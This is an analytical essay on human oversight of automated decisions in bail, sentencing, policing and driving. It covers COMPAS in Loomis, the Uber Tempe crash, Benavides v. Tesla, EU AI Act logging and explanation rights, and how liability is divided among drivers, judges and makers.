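An override can correct a prediction only if the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks, or can see that one of the tool's inputs is wrong. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study met this condition, but most of the other judges had the same reports and used them badly. Because access to more information is not enough, a court should also tell its judges which facts have proved useful and which, like an out-of-state address, have not.

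Judges should record why they depart from a score. Good and bad judges override at similar rates and for similar defendants, so the number of overrides is almost no help in telling them apart. A recorded reason can show whether the judge disagreed with the prediction or accepted it and chose mercy. A court can check a disagreement with the prediction against results, but it has to debate a decision to show mercy on its merits.

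Judges' written reasons can also expose faulty records. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing documents for a sample of the decisions that no decision tree could explain. Every decision in the sample involved a clerical error, charges from outside the county or a case detail missing from the data. If a judge writes that an arrest on the file belongs to someone else, a clerk can correct the record before another judge relies on it.

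A court can require a short reason for every decision, including those that follow the score, so that judges do not follow a doubtful score just to avoid the paperwork. A note such as "Low score, steady job, no earlier missed dates" takes a few seconds to write and shows that the judge looked at more than the number.

Judges also need to learn how their decisions turned out, but individual statistics are a poor way to show them. The average judge in Angelova and colleagues' study handled about 610 cases and released roughly 500 people. If 16 per cent of those released misbehaved, chance alone could easily move that figure by three percentage points either way, which is more than the 2.4 points that overrides added on average. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but mostly could not reliably identify them.

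Pooling the results by reason would work better. The 62 judges made about 6,800 overrides. If they gave the same reason for a tenth of these, analysts would have about 680 cases to test whether it predicted anything. For people whom judges jailed, analysts could look at similar defendants whom other judges released. A judge would then learn that an out-of-state address is a bad reason to detain someone, which is more useful than a noisy personal score.

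## How much must the person understand or predict?

"Understanding" a system can mean foreseeing what it will do next, knowing where it is unreliable, or being able to give reasons for its output. People who call for understanding often don't distinguish between these. But a judge who learns that an out-of-state address predicts very little can make better bail decisions without knowing how the software calculates a score.

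How much a person must know about a system depends on their task, and they may have one kind of knowledge without another. A driver may know from experience that a car brakes late at one junction without knowing why. An officer may know that a tool rates men from one district too high but be unable to guess the next man's score. A developer may know the tool's formula but have no data on how often it is wrong in a new city. Sterz and colleagues' term "epistemic access" could cover all of this knowledge, but they require only enough of it to reduce the risk.

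| | Foreseeing the next output | Knowing where the system is unreliable | Giving reasons for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Needed at level 2, to recognise a wrong manoeuvre as it begins | Needed, to watch more closely or switch the system off in time | Little use on the road, though investigators may want reasons after a crash |
| Officer | Little use, since the score is already on the screen | Needed, to decide how far to trust the score | Useful for spotting a false record, but a stop needs independent grounds anyway |
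| Judge | Little use | Needed, to decide how much weight the score deserves | Needed, because the defendant is usually owed reasons and may contest them |

### What Tesla drivers expected

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed interviews with people who had used a level 2 system, the test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", on real roads. An earlier project had recruited 103 users through social media, and the researchers included 99 of them. They used software to find passages where words such as "brake" appeared close to words such as "safe" or "trust". They then judged from each passage whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it.

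These are the study's counts of such passages, added up for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane:

| | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Driver felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Driver trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Driver did not trust the car | 1 | 9 |

Drivers mostly felt safe when the car did what they wanted. But in 15 of the 61 passages where it did not, they still felt safe or trusted it. Some had a sensible reason, such as keeping a foot on the pedal so that they could take over at once. Others believed that the car drove better than they did. One said the car had moved into lanes that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later, so often that the driver ruled out coincidence.

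That belief makes errors harder to recognise. A driver who assumes an odd manoeuvre must be clever will wait to see what it is for, and at 108 km/h the car travels 60 metres during a two-second wait. Other participants were more wary. One said the car "can just do something wrong very fast", such as braking hard for a pedestrian at a crossing.

The interviews recorded what drivers felt and believed. The researchers did not test whether drivers could predict the car's next move or name the conditions in which it was likely to fail, and they had no data from the cars to check the drivers' accounts. People who join a test programme and volunteer for an interview about it may also know more than the average buyer. The study therefore shows that drivers can feel safe with a car that is not doing what they want, but it does not show how often this leads to mistakes.

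The study also leaves open whether drivers always knew which mode was active. Participants talked about both Full Self-Driving and Tesla's standard Autopilot, and most did not name the particular feature, such as lane centring, behind the behaviour they described. This does not show that they were confused, but confusion would be dangerous because a driver who thinks the car is steering when only the cruise control is on may let it drift out of its lane. The name "Full Self-Driving" is also unhelpful because it suggests level 4 automation when the system is level 2.

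Manufacturers can make a car's next move easier to predict. One participant, who had not trusted the car to choose its lane, gained confidence when it announced each lane change and waited for confirmation. The participant did not need to know how the software had chosen the lane.

### Loomis and the secret formula

A judge who cites a risk score must be able to explain what it contributed to the decision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a score that nobody in the courtroom could fully explain.

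Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report to the trial judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless mentioned them when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

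Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program weighed each factor. He relied on earlier cases in which judges had used reports that the defendant was not allowed to see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and the court said he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the score misleading. The court also found that the trial judge had given the score little or no weight.

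The court's answer let Loomis see the facts that went into his score, but not how they affected it. Suppose three of the 12 arrests had really been his cousin's. Loomis could have proved this, but nobody could have told him whether his score should drop from 8 to 7 or to 3. Even the lawyers disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis claimed that the program treated it as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men.

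The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that:

- the developer has kept the weighting of factors and the calculation secret;
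- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
- the corrections department was meant to use it for treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

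Judges learn from these warnings that they should be careful, but not how careful. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders still does not know whether to treat a black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, treat it as a 5 or ignore it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding" of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. They had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, over her objection. She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. An appeal court would struggle to enforce that distinction if it cannot tell how much the score influenced the judge.

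### A ten-euro phone contract

European law has gone further on secret formulas, in a case with much lower stakes than prison. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how the rating was produced, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data equal weight and supplied information suggesting that her credit was very good. It claimed the rest was a trade secret.

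An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, to check whether a company's explanation of her score was true, a woman needed the formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and a year of other scores calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, but a company cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex.

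The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. For example, the company might say that she would have passed with one unpaid bill instead of three. Loomis lacked this information about his arrests. Northpointe could have provided it without publishing the formula, by running the program again with nine arrests instead of 12.

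A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access when a business secret was at stake. In *Loomis*, by contrast, even the judges never saw the formula, because Northpointe claimed it was secret.

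A European defendant in Loomis's position could not simply rely on the Austrian ruling, because the GDPR does not cover how criminal courts handle such cases. The ruling also concerns automated decisions, although since SCHUFA these can include a score that someone else relies on heavily.

This kind of explanation also has limits. "You would have passed if you lived in another district" may be true, but it is hardly a good reason to refuse someone a phone. It gives the woman something to object to, but neither she nor the phone company can learn from it how often the assessment is wrong.

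### Instructions for the user, explanations for the defendant

The AI Act deals with reliability and reasons in separate articles. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that include its expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. When appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups. For a bail tool, this should be more useful than the Wisconsin warnings, because a judge could learn how much less accurate the tool is for defendants under 21, for example. But the instructions go to the court as deployer, so someone has to make sure the judge reads them.

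Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who faces a decision based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This could help a defendant or someone on a police list, but EU or national law may make exceptions. A court might also comply by saying that the system's score was one of five factors, without explaining why the score was high.

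Articles 13 and 86 may start to apply at different times. The 2026 postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 13 is in those sections, so it applies to police and court tools from December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If that date still stands, people may already have a right to explanations from deployers who are not yet entitled to the instructions they would need to explain well. However, the postponed sections also contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful how much anyone can demand before December 2027.

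### When explanations raise only trust

The research described so far gives little support for the idea that an explanation that satisfies the defendant also helps the judge notice errors. In the Dutch police experiment, short explanations made no significant difference to trust, and Green found that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. Sterz and colleagues cite more encouraging results for classifiers that give a person a short list to choose from, which made decisions more accurate in certain tasks. Training people and showing them how confident the system is have had inconsistent benefits.

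Trust can rise without any gain in accuracy. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the tool | 72% | 88% |
| Correct final decisions | 76% | 76% |
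| Tool's errors caught | 12 | 4 |

The people who saw explanations agreed with the tool far more often than those who didn't, and would probably have said they understood it better. Their decisions were no more accurate, and they caught a third as many of its errors. An agency that only asked its staff whether the explanations helped would miss this.

An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it points to something the person can check. If the explanation is "high risk because of three missed court dates", the judge can look in the file and may find that one of the dates belongs to somebody else. "High risk because of criminal history" sounds just as reasonable but doesn't tell the judge what to look up.

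### Simple models or tested ones

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model simple enough for anyone to work out the score by hand. In *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that is typical, a court loses no accuracy by choosing the simpler model, and the defence can challenge both the facts and the points assigned to each.

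A simple model can still be secret or flawed. VioGén's formula is reportedly simple but undisclosed. The Los Angeles points system was simple enough to fit on a card, but it was flawed because it gave people a point every time the police stopped them. But because the rule was so simple, outsiders who learned of it could see the flaw.

The case for opaque models is strongest where no simple model can do the job. Nobody can write a short rule for recognising a pedestrian in heavy rain, and people would learn much less about a car's safety from reading its code than from the crash record over 50 million driverless miles. Drivers already rely on brakes whose workings they could not explain, because engineers have tested them.

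That argument depends on the testing, and the test results for COMPAS were inconsistent. A New York study found it 71 per cent accurate. In 2007, reviewers in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second Californian study in 2010 described it as reliable, although the COMPAS scale for violent reoffending fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin had not completed its own study when the trial judge cited Loomis's scores, so nobody knew how well the secret formula worked there.

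For bail and sentencing, courts could reasonably start with a simple, published model and require the seller of anything more complex to prove that it predicts better on local cases. One or two more correct predictions per 100 might not be worth much to a court that has to explain the result to a defendant. If the gain is larger, the court could still use the opaque tool, provided that the defence can have the score recalculated with corrected facts and that judges know for which defendants the tool is most often wrong.

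## Who answers when something goes wrong?

A defendant whose score is recalculated with the right facts learns what went wrong. He may also want to know who should have noticed the error and who will compensate him for the weeks he spent in jail. People who ask for decisions to be traceable may therefore want a reconstruction of what happened, the names of those who could have prevented it, or someone legally liable.

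Each of these is possible without the others. Engineers can replay the last six seconds before a crash in detail even if no court ever holds anyone liable. An insurer may have to pay for an accident that nobody could have prevented. The philosophers' tracing condition concerns people who understood the system and their responsibility for it, but a court may punish someone whose understanding falls well short of that.

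### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. News coverage and the system's design can be enough to cause this, without anyone planning it.

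One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

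American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. The operator's position also matters. The pilots of Flight 447 could tell that something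 was wrong, though the system left them badly placed to correct it.

Her argument is about how Americans perceive blame, and she does not examine liability law. It also has to be applied carefully to individual cases, because an operator can be a convenient target and still be partly at fault.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She wrote before the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had finished its investigation and published the full reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

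| Time before impact | What the software did | What the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 s | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
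| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the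 software did not brake hard even to lessen the impact.

### Who could have prevented it

Vasquez could have stopped in time. Herzberg was about 107 metres ahead when the software first detected her, and nothing blocked the view. At 71 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over travels about 50 metres, and the car could then have stopped within about another 22 metres. An attentive driver could therefore have waited until about 3.6 seconds before impact to start reacting. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of her time looking down while the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

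Uber also had several earlier chances to prevent the crash. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems interfered with each other. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber solved the interference problem within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency, so interference was not a good reason to disable the emergency braking.

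Managers had also removed a safeguard against inattention. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

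The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The NTSB does not decide who is to blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits over damage from an accident. These limits encourage a frank account of what happened, but people seeking compensation have to prove much of it again.

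### One prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on terms that neither side disclosed, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case. According to Fortune (2019), she also recommended further investigation of Vasquez.

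Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that, with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

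Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept. She had enough time to brake and had chosen to bring a phone, so she was not blameless. But she was the only person prosecutors charged, although the NTSB had found that Uber's decisions contributed to the crash. The criminal case addressed a real failure but left the others to a private settlement and Uber's own reforms. A fairer account would hold her responsible for looking away and Uber responsible for building a system in which one person's inattention could be fatal.

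### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility in a way that criminal courts usually do not. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

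In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others, make up more than four fifths of the $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

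Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case is still pending. The company blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs respond that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

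The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the $243 million verdict against Tesla would oblige manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

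Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company that contributed less to a crash than the driver can still deserve punishment if it knowingly encouraged drivers to rely too much on the system. The appeals court must decide whether Tesla did anything that bad, which cannot be inferred from its 33 per cent share of responsibility.

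The verdict suggests that a driver's obvious fault need not protect the manufacturer. McGee, like Vasquez, was distracted by a phone, but the jury still considered what the company had built and how it had presented it. The verdict took more than six years, and the appeal could still reverse it.

### Deciding in advance who answers

Britain and Germany have passed laws that assign responsibility before a crash. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how the car drives. If the car needs someone who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge"; otherwise, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

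While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand and the person does not take over before the time runs out. It also does not cover duties unrelated to the driving, such as having insurance.

| | Who answers for the driving | What the human must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (level 2) | The driver | Watch the road and drive safely |
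| UK car with a user-in-charge | The authorised company while the car drives itself | Remain fit to drive and respond to a transition demand |
| UK car without a user-in-charge | The authorised company for the driving, the licensed operator for oversight of the journey | Passengers have no driving duties |
| German autonomous vehicle | The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage, usually without proof of fault | A technical supervisor approves manoeuvres or switches the system off |

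The British company would normally face regulatory penalties, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation, rather than a charge of dangerous driving. It commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies as a result. Victims can claim compensation separately under a 2018 law, which requires the insurer to pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

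Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, covers vehicles that operate without a driver in approved areas. A person called the technical supervisor, who usually works remotely, can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself. The supervisor's duties are therefore closer to what remote staff can do in the time they have. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

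The British scheme is not yet fully in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and expected to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, ordinary motorists will not benefit from the immunity in 2026.

The British Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because neither car could have passed its test. Uber's prototype depended on a human monitor, and Autopilot is a driver assistance system. The Act protects people in cars that can drive without their attention. It leaves the old rule in place at level 2, where drivers' attention is least reliable and the risk of a moral crumple zone is greatest. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making it easier to hold the manufacturer responsible alongside the driver, as the jury in Miami did.

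### Recording who or what was driving

These rules work only if someone can establish whether the car or the human was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that may hand control back to the driver on motorways, requires a recorder that stores when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. German law requires similar cars to store the time and position whenever control changes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. It normally requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

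For driverless vehicles, German law also requires the keeper to store data in events such as an accident or a near miss. These data include speed, commands from outside and the manoeuvres that a supervisor approved. Investigators could learn from them that a supervisor approved a dangerous manoeuvre, but they would also need the images the supervisor saw to judge whether the video was too poor to reveal the danger.

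A record of only whether the software was on or off would have settled little in Tempe. The software was clearly driving until 0.02 seconds before impact, when Vasquez touched the wheel, so a rule that blamed whoever was in control at impact would have blamed her. Investigators could see what had happened because Uber gave them the software's changing classifications and the video of Vasquez's eyes. Regulators should therefore require companies to record data from the seconds before a handover as well as its time, and make sure that investigators and victims can get these records without the company's cooperation.

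### What police and courts record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the logs must also show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers and deployers must generally keep logs under their control for at least six months. Like the Act's other requirements for police and court tools, Article 12 applies from December 2027.

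Article 12 does not expressly require a log of who read a risk score, what they decided or why. A log could therefore show that the software produced an "8" at 10.14 but not whether the judge opened the file. Six months is also a short time to keep a log in a criminal case. A defendant whose appeal begins a year after sentencing may find that the court has deleted it, unless another law or the court's own rules required the court to keep it.

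Under the Law Enforcement Directive, EU police forces already have a separate duty to log when someone consults or discloses personal data in their automated systems. The log must make it possible to establish the reason and, as far as possible, who did it. It can show that an officer looked at a man's entry before stopping him, but not whether the officer would have stopped him without seeing it.

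A lawyer tracing a decision back to a score would need the software version, the inputs, the output, the time the officer or judge saw it, the decision and the reason for it. None of this is technically difficult to record. A court that already asks judges to give a short reason for every decision could store that reason with the score.

### Does the suspect or defendant find out?

A record is of little use to people who don't know it exists. Defendants have the better chance of finding out, because the score often appears in a report that both sides receive, as it did in Loomis's case.

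Someone on a police list may never learn that he is on it. Officers can visit or stop him without mentioning a score, and if they do not charge him, there is no trial at which his lawyer could ask about it. If they do charge him, the prosecution may rely on what the officers found during the stop without saying why they chose him. Spain's new rule requires police to tell a woman her VioGén level, but she is the person they are protecting, not a suspect.

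The AI Act does not fully close this gap. Deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but for law enforcement the Act refers to the information rights in the Law Enforcement Directive. Those rights let people ask what data the police hold about them, and national law may delay, restrict or refuse the answer, for example to protect an investigation. Some secrecy is justified, since a suspect who learns of a surveillance operation may destroy evidence, but the reasons for it are weaker once the police have made an arrest or closed the case. It would be reasonable to require disclosure at that point unless a judge agrees to a further delay.

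### Who can be sued over a score?

The judge who makes a court decision signs it, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. An appeal can get a defendant out of jail, but the defendant usually can't get money from the judge, because American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts. The appeal court reviews the judge's decision, not the business that supplied the score. Northpointe, which supplied the score in Loomis's case, was not a party to it.

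A lawsuit in New Jersey tested whether victims can hold a tool's maker directly liable. In 2017, a man whom a court had released from custody a few days earlier allegedly shot and killed Christian Rodgers. The state's courts used the PSA, the bail tool from the Dane County trial. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation behind the PSA under New Jersey's product liability law, arguing that the tool was defective because it had underestimated the danger.

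The federal courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the PSA worked well. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's law because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and it was neither a physical object nor sufficiently like one. Even if the court had called it a product, Rodgers's mother would still have had to show that the score caused the release, and the judge was free to depart from the score.

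To justify using the score, courts rely on the judge's freedom, and the maker can rely on the same freedom to deny having caused the result. The judge is immune, the maker is out of reach of a lawsuit, and the public agency that chose the tool may have protections of its own. Everyone can point to the judge, who signed the decision but could not have found the flaw in the tool.

Suing the police is easier in some cases. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match, sued the city and police officials. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to new limits on arrests that start with a match. The settlement changed practice across the department, which disciplining two officers would not have done. But Williams could prove he was the wrong man. A person whom officers stop repeatedly because of a high score has no such proof, since the score may be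 a fair estimate and still a bad reason to stop him.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, making it easier to hold software makers liable. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), property damage and loss of data. Loss of liberty alone is not a ground for compensation, so the directive will probably help the victim of a faulty car more than someone jailed for two months because of a faulty score.

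### Does a named human make control real?

There is a good case for naming someone who must answer when something goes wrong. People who know they will have to answer for a decision have a reason to take care, and an injured person needs somewhere to take a complaint. Unlike a score, a judge with a duty to give reasons can explain and correct a decision. Without a named person, every organisation involved can pass the complaint to the next one.

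But the Tempe crash shows that making a human responsible can also make a system less safe. Because Uber treated the driver as its main protection in an emergency, it let its software hold back braking and switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. The driver, Vasquez, was clearly responsible on paper. She knew that phones were forbidden and that she could lose her job for using one, but she still took her eyes off the road. Regular checks of the videos or a second person in the car might have prevented that.

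A useful test is to ask what the organisation would have to change if it could not name a person to answer for failures. If a car company would have to add a brake, or a court would have to check the tool's accuracy, the person is standing in for a missing safeguard. If those safeguards already exist and the person adds something to them, such as a judge's knowledge of why a defendant missed a hearing, naming that person does more than assign blame.

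Liability should also match the power each party had. A driver can answer for watching the road but not for software that discards a pedestrian's position from a second ago. A judge can answer for following a score that contradicts the case file, while the agency that bought the tool should answer for whether it had been tested, and the maker for its claims about accuracy. Dividing liability is harder than naming one person, because several parties may be liable for the same harm and each will try to blame the others. Juries and insurers already divide responsibility this way after ordinary crashes, and they can do so for automated systems if the records survive and the victim is allowed to see them.
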